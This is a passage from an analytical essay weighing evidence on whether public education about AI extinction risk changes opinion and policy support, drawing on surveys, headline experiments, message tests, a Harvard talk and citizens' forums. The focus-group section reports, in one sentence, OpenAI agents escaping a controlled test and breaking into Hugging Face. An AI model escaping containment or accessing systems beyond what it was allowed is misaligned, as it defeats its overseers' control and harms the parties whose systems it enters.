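People report their education fairly reliably. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the full report on the June survey, found that 61 percent of people with postgraduate degrees rated AI's risks as high, compared with 51 percent of those with a high school diploma or less. Most of that difference arises because about 17 percent of the least educated group weren't sure, compared with about 5 percent of postgraduates. Among people who gave a rating, about 65 percent of postgraduates and 62 percent of the least educated rated the risks as high. On a different question, 43 percent of postgraduates were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 54 percent of the least educated. People who used AI several times a day were less likely to be mainly concerned (42 percent) than those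 who used it less than several times a week (62 percent). Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid it.

In the same survey, 73 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for people to understand what AI is. That is encouraging for anyone planning a course, although people with less education, who would presumably have more to gain, were less likely to hold this view.

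### Experts and the public

AI experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on work and the economy, which is a harder problem for the education claim. Pew surveyed about 1,000 AI experts alongside the public. According to 80,000 Hours, 73 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. On the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 percent. Wiblin, who interviewed Yam, adds that 56 percent of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25 percent of experts.

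In the German survey, the public and 119 academic AI researchers rated the same statements, some of which were about catastrophe. The table gives the average likelihood each group expected.

| Within ten years, AI ... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 |
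| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

The experts considered every statement about catastrophe much less likely than the public did. If a lack of knowledge were keeping fear of extinction low, the experts should be more afraid than the public, but in this comparison they were less afraid. Advocates who say the public will worry once it understands AI have to explain why so many experts are not worried.

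Some of the gap is probably an artifact of the survey. Each person rated only 15 of 71 statements, so each figure for the experts rests on about 25 people. When asked how good or bad each development would be, the public rated the destruction of humanity at minus 43, less bad than AI supervising people's private lives (minus 51) or criminals misusing AI (minus 66). Hardly anyone would really prefer extinction to surveillance, so many respondents probably chose answers near the middle of the scale for a statement they didn't take seriously. If they did the same when rating its likelihood, the average of minus 20 overstates how plausible they find it.

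The row on jobs shows that experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, yet they rated the prospect as slightly good (plus 3), while the public rated it as clearly bad (minus 34). The two groups mostly agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it would be welcome. More information about AI wouldn't settle that disagreement, which may stem from experts having less reason to fear for their own income.

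Experts may also be optimistic because of who becomes an expert. Yam and Wiblin both pointed out that people who expected AI to do harm might have avoided the industry or left it. That would make experts a biased sample, though their judgments could still be right.

### Knowing AI and knowing the argument

Advocates can also reply that general expertise in AI is different from familiarity with the case for catastrophe. A researcher may know how to train a neural network and never have read why a system might resist being shut down. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI researchers and engineers how well they knew various technical terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Nobody was unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms. But 63 percent had never heard of instrumental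 convergence, the principle behind Hinton's subgoals, or had heard the term and knew nothing more. For the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems pursue what people intend, the figure was 33 percent. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't fit the 37 percent who in its table knew at least a little about it.)

Among Field's respondents, those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly. The other group saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, and knew the safety concepts better.

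Field's survey is the best support here for the first of the five steps, since it showed gaps in knowledge even among experts, but it is weaker support for the second, changed belief. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from an AI safety fellowship, which people join because they already worry and where they then learn the vocabulary. About a tenth of those Field contacted replied. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although far fewer knew what instrumental convergence was, so many accepted that there was a problem without knowing the term. They may have worked out the danger for themselves or absorbed it from colleagues, or the statement may have been too mild to reject.

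### How far experts disagree

Even people who know the arguments thoroughly reach opposite conclusions. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers it effectively zero. LeCun has debated the question in public for years, so unfamiliarity with the other side can't explain his view.

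In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) measured the spread more systematically by surveying 2,778 researchers in 2023. Each respondent received one of three differently worded questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the most general version gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

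This spread is a problem for the information-deficit model, because experts have no single view for the public to adopt. A well-informed person could put the risk near zero, as LeCun does, near certainty, as Yampolskiy does, or at the median of 5 percent.

Even so, 5 percent is vastly higher than Price's aviation standard would allow, so some experts who call extinction unlikely may still find the risk unacceptable. The public's answers about likelihood are hard to interpret too. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in a 2023 American survey, 48 percent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These add up to more than 100 percent, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements, unless different people skipped each question. They could have been thinking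 of humans using controllable AI to destroy each other, but some were probably just inclined to agree with survey statements.

### Distrust of the messenger

People may also have heard the warning and discounted it because it comes from AI companies. Axios puts the obvious response as "Then why are you racing to build it?" The companies work with new models weeks before release and see early data on later ones months in advance, so the public can't easily check their answer or tell an honest warning about an unreleased system from an advertisement for it.

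Pew's 2025 survey suggests that suspicion of hype is less common than this account implies. Based on what they had heard or read about AI, 21 percent of Americans said people had made it a bigger deal than it really is, 36 percent said a smaller deal, and 36 percent said the descriptions were about right. Most of the public therefore accepts that AI matters a great deal. People can believe that and still distrust those in charge, and Yam and Wiblin report that Pew found little confidence in either companies or government to manage AI. That kind of distrust is more likely to keep people from making the warning a priority than from believing it.

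None of this shows whether the same warning would persuade more people if someone else gave it. Field's survey came close to testing this. He randomly assigned respondents to read a passage by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who wrote a leading textbook, by the technologist Bill Joy, or by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose text is a vivid scenario of the near future, or a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. But the passages also differed in content and tone, so the survey can't show whether the author's reputation affected the responses. A proper test would give everyone the same text and change only the named author, perhaps to an AI executive, a university scientist or a local sheriff. If people are unworried only because they haven't heard the argument, the name should make little difference, but if they distrust the industry, the executive's version should persuade the fewest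 people.

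## Experiments that expose people to short warnings about AI

In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments to test whether reading about AI wiping out humanity makes people care less about the harm AI does now. They varied what news headlines said about AI and kept the style constant. Their results, published in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), also show how much a brief warning changes what people believe, which is the second of the education claim's five steps.

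### Five headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3). Nobody could take part in more than one study. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a flattering result afterward.

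In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five headlines about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be. In Study 2, participants separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in Study 3 they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

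The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was higher than the control group's by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Study 3 also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the difference was 0.31 points. That is a smaller effect relative to the scale, at about 3 percent of its range, compared with 6 or 7 percent for the five-point scale.

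The ten-point result is also less certain. If the headlines had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about 4 percent of the time. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests a few will look convincing by luck. Adjusting for the number of tests raises the 4 percent to 25 percent, which makes the evidence too weak to rely on.

A few headlines can therefore change beliefs a little. Headlines have almost no room to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off, so people may have changed their answers simply because they saw that journalists treat the danger as real. An advocate could reasonably argue that a full explanation would have a larger effect.

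The same headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, so the gap between the two kinds of concern shrank by only 0.10 and 0.13 points. The education claim is about this gap, so these smaller changes matter more to it than the full increases of 0.28 and 0.25. About half or more of the effect may have come from a general impression that AI is powerful or dangerous.

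Participants in Study 3 rated existential risks well below immediate harms on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. This is odd if they were imagining the end of humanity, and it resembles the German survey in which people rated extinction as less bad than surveillance. People who rate the impact of extinction about the same as the impact of biased software either haven't pictured extinction or don't take the question seriously, so they are unlikely to prioritize it the way advocates expect.

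### Does fear of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis assumes that people have a limited pool of worry, so that worrying more about one thing leaves less for others. Critics of extinction warnings have made similar arguments for years. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender call wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat of AI, and its potential to wipe out humanity imagined. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* is more conciliatory, arguing that work on tangible problems, such as facial recognition that tracks individuals, can also reduce existential risk, so there is no need to make extinction a global priority.

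If the hypothesis is right, people who read about catastrophe should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

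Only one of the seven results goes in the predicted direction. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This is the largest difference in the table, but its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 did not find this drop, and its result deserves more weight because the study was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

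Most of the increases are also too small to distinguish from zero. After adjustment, only the 0.18 increase in Study 1 is clearly more than chance. Warnings about catastrophe therefore seem to leave concern about immediate harms roughly unchanged. This is consistent with the Clearer Thinking survey, in which people who worried about superintelligence also tended to worry about scams.

This is good evidence that reading about catastrophic risks doesn't distract individuals from present ones, at least right after they read. It is weaker evidence about institutions. A newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited time, so extinction could displace wage theft from the agenda even if every reader and legislator still worried about both. Hoes worded her conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring"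 at the expense of attention to present problems.

People who want to lead with everyday concerns also cite the study. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls the finding good news while arguing that campaigners must start from what the public already cares about. But the finding supports leading with extinction at least as well. If warnings about extinction raise concern about catastrophe without reducing other concerns, there is one less reason to avoid them. Advocates of starting with jobs or scams need to know whether talk of immediate harms raises or lowers concern about catastrophe. One group in each study read only about immediate harms, so the data could be used to test this, but Hoes and Gilardi's written results cover only the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

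### Petitions and support for regulation

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it. Study 2 added questions about AI governance and policy. These answers are directly relevant to the fourth of the five steps, changed policy preference, and signing a petition is closer to real political behavior than rating a statement. Another question, about the importance of other societal issues, would have helped assess the third step, changed priority. The main article lists all these measures but reports no effects on them.

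Study 3 left out all of these questions, so it did not retest the earlier findings on petitions and policy. The authors have put their data in a public archive, where other researchers can calculate the effects. Until someone does, the best-known experiment on AI warnings provides evidence of a small change in belief, and whether the later steps follow remains an open question.

Noah Wilson's pilot study did ask about regulation. One of his four texts was a three-minute explanation of superintelligence that borrowed an example from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who inherits a company must hire an adult to run it but can't tell honest applicants from schemers. Afterward, 52 percent of its readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56 percent said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. If his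 100 participants were evenly divided among the texts, those figures represent 13 and 14 people. The lack of a control group also limits these results.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, asked Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Its authors work for Seismic, Blue State (a campaign agency) and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank). The paper doesn't name an outside funder.

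The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They compared the messages using maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

Respondents therefore saw 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages in all, so each of the 18 different messages appeared about 3,500 times. A message that was no better or worse than the others would be picked as most compelling in about a quarter of its appearances, or nearly 900 times. Each person saw each message about three times, so these aren't 3,500 independent opinions, but the numbers are still large enough that luck is unlikely to explain big differences between the messages.

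MaxDiff has an advantage over ordinary ratings because people have to choose among worries. When pollsters ask about one worry at a time, people can call all of them very important, as most Americans did when AP-NORC asked about human control and protecting workers.

Messages about jobs scored best on average, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, while inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often chosen as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six.

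With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down a theme's average. The mental health average rises to zero without a message about AI being a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." A score of zero means that people chose the messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style, and extinction's low ranking across so many groups suggests that the problem wasn't just one clumsy sentence.

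Weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic concern. People seem to have found catastrophe more compelling when they already knew how it could happen. Messages about these weapons appealed especially to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The authors suspect that worries about global security at the time raised the scores.

### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people may resist warnings about extinction. People may avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and so fail to see how quickly AI could improve, or find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary for a wider audience, says that the message test validates the case against extinction narratives. But in the full paper, Trippenbach and colleagues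 acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

The test results count against the explanation that reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction. Messages about children did better still, even though participants in Seismic's focus groups repeatedly connected that theme with the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The authors also report that searches for "AI suicide" surged after Raine's death became news, so people paid attention to a very painful reminder of death.

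The test didn't measure whether people misjudge exponential growth. A person who underestimates how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take, but the messages about jobs did best. Even if the bias is real, it doesn't obviously support the claim about education, because research cited in the paper shows that the bias persists in highly educated people who know about it.

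The lack of personal reference fits the results best. Most people have had a job or worried about a child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. However, respondents without children also ranked messages about children second, so the messages' appeal can't depend entirely on personal circumstances. The effect the authors cite was originally about memory. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but that doesn't show that they find it more persuasive or will act on it.

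A simpler explanation is that people think other problems deserve attention first. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a 2023 survey that asked Americans about a public statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other priorities mattered more. People might give this reason to avoid an upsetting subject, so the survey doesn't rule out the psychological accounts. But it does show that we don't need a theory about fear of death to explain why extinction came last.

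### What a low rank means

A MaxDiff test compares messages only with one another, so it can't show whether any of them works better than no message. Respondents had to choose the most and least compelling message in every set, so the ranking could have been the same even if all 18 messages, including the one ranked last, had doubled readers' understanding of the risks they described.

Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't ask what people knew or believed before and after reading. Messages about jobs may have won because respondents already worried about jobs. In that case the test measured existing priorities, and a campaign using the winning messages would mostly tell people what they already think.

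A high rank also doesn't show that a message will lead to action. The jobs theme scored best for getting people to sign a petition, but people in the focus groups rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They cared deeply about jobs, but often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility.

ControlAI and Seismic can therefore both be partly right. Short messages about extinction seem to be a poor choice for someone who needs signatures this month, because the alternatives currently appeal to people more. But this test didn't address the question that advocates of education care about, which is whether a longer explanation could change what appeals to people.

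### Making a distant risk personal

If people disregard catastrophe because they can't connect it with their own lives, a warning that makes the connection for them should work better. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested this idea at the University of Michigan on two subjects other than AI risk: cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites. Participants spent several minutes writing a story about how such an event would affect them, while an AI system given some information about their circumstances suggested the next few words. In the science study, the story had them waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut the grants that pay for specialists' training.

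The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same subject, and with others who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The science study had 1,007 participants and the satellite study had 894. Participants then answered questions about how close the issue felt to their own lives and what the government should do.

Writing a personal story made both issues feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a rise of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of the group past about 64 percent of it. The effects on policy attitudes were much less consistent. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal story raised support by 0.16 standard deviations for science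 funding and 0.54 for protecting satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, it raised support by 0.10 for science funding, which could be chance, and by 0.67 for protecting satellites.

Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of the effect of the expert's story. Compared with unrelated writing, it made the issues feel closer by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations but hardly changed policy attitudes (about −0.1 to 0.1). A well-written explanation can make readers feel that an issue concerns them without much changing what they want from government.

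The personal stories may have changed attitudes more in the satellite study because fewer people had a political opinion about satellites. The researchers also used a longer and more sensitive set of attitude questions in that study, which makes the two studies hard to compare. In both studies, the estimated effects were larger for people who knew less about the subject. In the science study, the effect on attitudes was close to zero among those who knew more.

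Most people know little about the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, just as they know little about satellites, but by the autumn of 2026 American politicians were fighting over it, as they do over science funding. Extinction is also harder to describe in personal terms than a cancelled appointment, because it would leave no one with a daily life to describe. A gradual loss of control would be easier to write about.

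### Executives' warnings and a real incident

A real event may partly substitute for personal experience. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes the results briefly and doesn't name a sponsor.

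The July script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the August round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into the company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people who would earlier have dismissed talk of future dangers as fearmongering now found it plausible.

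This supports the first two steps of the education claim, since people lacked information and changed their minds when they got it. But the information was a fact about something an AI system had done. The July participants heard a conclusion endorsed by famous people and remained divided, which fits the idea that people distrust the messengers. Neither group heard much theoretical argument about instrumental goals.

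The comparison is still weak. Engagious didn't assign people at random to the two scripts, and it doesn't report the size of the groups or the effect. News coverage of AI was also growing between July and August. The August script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed skeptics by itself. Participants responded by naming films and television shows, including *Terminator*, *2001* and *Maximum Overdrive*. To separate these influences, a researcher would need to assign people at random to hear the executives, the incident, both or neither.

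Both rounds started with problems that people already see before moving on to catastrophe. Engagious planned the script this way because it expected that talking about present worries would earn the speaker some credibility. It may be right, but no script started with extinction, so we can't tell whether the order helped.

### Support for policy without fear of catastrophe

In the July round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives liked such specific measures better than "more regulation" in general, because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

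If this holds beyond a few focus groups, people can reach the fourth step without taking the second. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence may want a kill switch on AI for the same reason they want one on a table saw. Trippenbach and colleagues base their strategy on a similar hope. They argue that anger over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and that these measures would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that the same anger could lead only to age limits for chatbots.

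Fear of AI may still affect what kind of regulation people want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which respondents chose between proposed forms of regulation with different features. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for rules that put safety ahead of innovation. They differed less from other respondents on whether government or industry should do the regulating, and whether rules should be national or international. The researchers didn't change anyone's view of the risk, so they can't show that this view caused the preference. They also measured views of AI's risk in general, not of extinction.

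The distinction matters for Miotti's proposed worldwide ban because a campaign that made people more afraid might win more support for safety in general but little for an international agreement. Among Engagious's participants, some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States put on itself, and most of them favored a binding international agreement. Thinking about China seems to have led them to that view, but ControlAI's staff spend most of a briefing explaining other things.

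### How long a warning lasts

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's studies answered the questions only once, and the Seismic test took place over two days. Neither can show whether a warning still has an effect a month later, after participants have read hundreds of other headlines.

Research on other news topics gives some reason for optimism that the effects of short warnings can last. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a systematic review of studies that followed people over time, which concluded that the way a news story frames an issue can affect people beyond the first exposure. That review wasn't about warnings of extinction, and an effect that outlasts the first exposure may still fade before an election.

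Data on internet searches are less encouraging. Trippenbach and colleagues show that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement that Rethink Priorities later asked about. The international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide. However, people can remain worried without searching, and the researchers call search data volatile.

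ControlAI's advertising plan depends on repeating the message. To test whether repetition works, a researcher could send one randomly chosen group a short explanation of AI risk every week for two months, send another group something unrelated, and ask both groups six months later about their beliefs, priorities and preferred policies.

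## Lectures, teaching material and long discussion

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines changed beliefs only slightly, but people learn very little from headlines. A lecture, a course or a weekend of discussion is a better test of what advocates of public education propose.

### An hour at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a book talk to about 180 people at Harvard University. He spent about 13 minutes summarizing the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. One was that language models may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13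 minutes.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event, using the same questions, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," assuming that outsiders did little to stop the companies. Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four of them didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

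The average change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Heard or read before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These averages are rough. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The newcomers' 12-point rise comes from nine people who each moved up about one range. The experts' fall comes from two people and could easily be chance.

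Still, the people who had heard least changed most, as the education claim predicts. Estimates from before the talk fit that claim less well, because they weren't significantly related to how much people had heard. If hearing the argument raises an estimate by 12 points and the rise lasts, people who had heard it many times should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people who keep reading also find the counterarguments. People who know little about AI risk but still spend an evening at a talk with that title may also be unusually worried to begin with. And Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who learned a lot from the talk may have decided that they had known very little before.

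The audience was already unusually worried about AI. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed with the 2023 public statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed with the same statement, though only four of the 89 people in Soares's audience were undergraduates. The audience's average estimate of the risk was also about three times the 16.2 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023. We therefore can't assume that a typical American would respond to the talk the same way. People with lower estimates have more room to raise them, but they may also be less willing to accept the speaker's argument.

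The high starting point also leaves little room to test the third of the five steps, changed priority. Agreement rose only from 93 to 96 percent, although strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. Even strong agreement doesn't show that people would rank AI above the cost of rent, because they didn't have to choose between the two.

The study had no comparison group. Outside events are unlikely to explain a change within an hour, but the audience may have been responding to the speaker or the mood of the room. A talented skeptic might have moved the same newcomers 12 points the other way. If so, the result is much less encouraging for education, because it means that people with unsettled views follow the last good speaker they heard.

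Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, and MIRI's strategy depends on such talks working. The survey was anonymous, which gave people less reason to try to please him, and he and Kestin published the experts' result even though it didn't favor his case. But 40 people who took the first survey didn't complete the second one. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the average rise is too high.

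Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. They read one further result more generously than I think the data allow

Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. The researchers treat greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and not just become confused, but people who give in to a persuasive speaker also feel more confident.

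### Three minutes of reading

In Noah Wilson's pilot study, about three minutes of reading seems to have had a much larger effect than an hour of talk did at Harvard. After the reading, 79 percent of participants said they were more concerned, and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. At Harvard, 33 percent raised their estimate of the risk.

Most of this difference probably comes from how the researchers measured change. Wilson surveyed people only once, after they had read the text, and asked how it had affected them. To answer accurately, a reader has to remember what she thought before reading and compare it with what she thinks now. She also has to ignore the hint in the question that the text was supposed to affect her. It is easier to answer as if the question were whether the text was worrying.

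A before-and-after study avoids this problem because nobody has to judge their own change. But it can miss changes because some people repeat their first answer to seem consistent, and the wide ranges in the Harvard survey would have missed small ones. Some of Wilson's readers may have become slightly more worried, but his 79 percent isn't a reliable measure of how many people changed their views.

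Wilson also calls the effect on concern "moderate," based on a statistic called Cohen's f. In his analysis, that statistic measures how much the results for the four texts differed from one another. It would have been zero if all four had raised readers' concern by the same amount, however large, so it can't be used to judge how much reading any of them changed people's minds.

All four texts argued that the danger is real, and none gave a skeptic's case. One said that people who know more about AI are generally more concerned about catastrophe, but surveys of the public mostly don't find this. Wilson had hoped to run larger studies, but later said he had no plans for one and had begun teaching in-person workshops for people without a technical background. Those workshops would be a good place to ask participants the same questions before and after.

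### Forums with balanced material

Deliberative polls come closer to teaching without persuading. The organizers survey a cross-section of the public, give participants briefing material with arguments on both sides, and have them discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then the organizers repeat the survey.

In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a community forum for Meta with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries. It rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in the United States, from 65.8 to 74.6 percent in Spain, and by 4 to 5 points in Brazil and Germany.

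They came to like AI better even as they learned about some of its faults. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

The discussions may not have caused all of the change. The share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys, so some apparently tried one for the first time and may have enjoyed it. Chang and colleagues also surveyed 1,108 people who didn't take part, but only 39 percent of those invited to the discussions came, so participants may have been more interested in AI than the comparison group. The figures above don't subtract any change among people who didn't take part.

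The main limitation of this evidence about education is that participants spent the weekend on 38 proposals about chatbots, such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations or offer romance. Nobody was trying to teach them how AI might escape human control. The result does suggest that teaching people about AI in general won't necessarily make them more afraid of it, so a campaign for "AI literacy" could leave concern about catastrophe unchanged or even reduce it.

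A Swiss citizens' assembly had more freedom to choose its subjects. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organizers chose the 40 from 734 people they had surveyed. In that survey, 63 percent were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59 percent were that concerned about job losses. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21 percent of the choices and preventing unemployment received 9 percent.

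The participants already ranked a concern close to catastrophe above a familiar everyday one. Yet after four days of lectures and discussion, the assembly's final proposals covered topics such as a federal AI office, job retraining, labels for human-made work, copyright and cybercrime. None was specifically about uncontrollable AI. The concern did appear in the preamble, where participants called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself.

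The lectures may have steered the participants. The organizers' summary of the opening lecture lists the history of AI, how it works, the computing power and energy it needs, and open models, but not loss of control. Participants were also writing for Swiss politicians, who can fund retraining much more easily than they can restrain an American AI company. A group of 40 people can also differ from the 734 by chance. In the exit survey, participants reported a more favorable view of AI than they had at the start, as the Meta participants did.

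Stanford's later forums have also dealt mostly with everyday decisions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law. The poll covered algorithms used in employment, health care and housing. In November 2025 the lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. That subject is closer to what worries people like Soares. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters but open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. The companies that took part included Meta and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in learning what would make customers comfortable.

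The Harvard study, the Meta forum report and the Swiss report all lack a follow-up survey months later, so they can't show whether any of the changes lasted. Such follow-up is possible. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin describes a deliberation experiment on other subjects in which researchers returned to participants a year later, at the time of the US midterm elections, to study how they voted.

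### Eight weeks of argument

In the longest of these exchanges, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI catastrophe. Eleven were concerned, most of them AI safety researchers or others who had studied the subject. The other 11 were skeptics, including nine "superforecasters," people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

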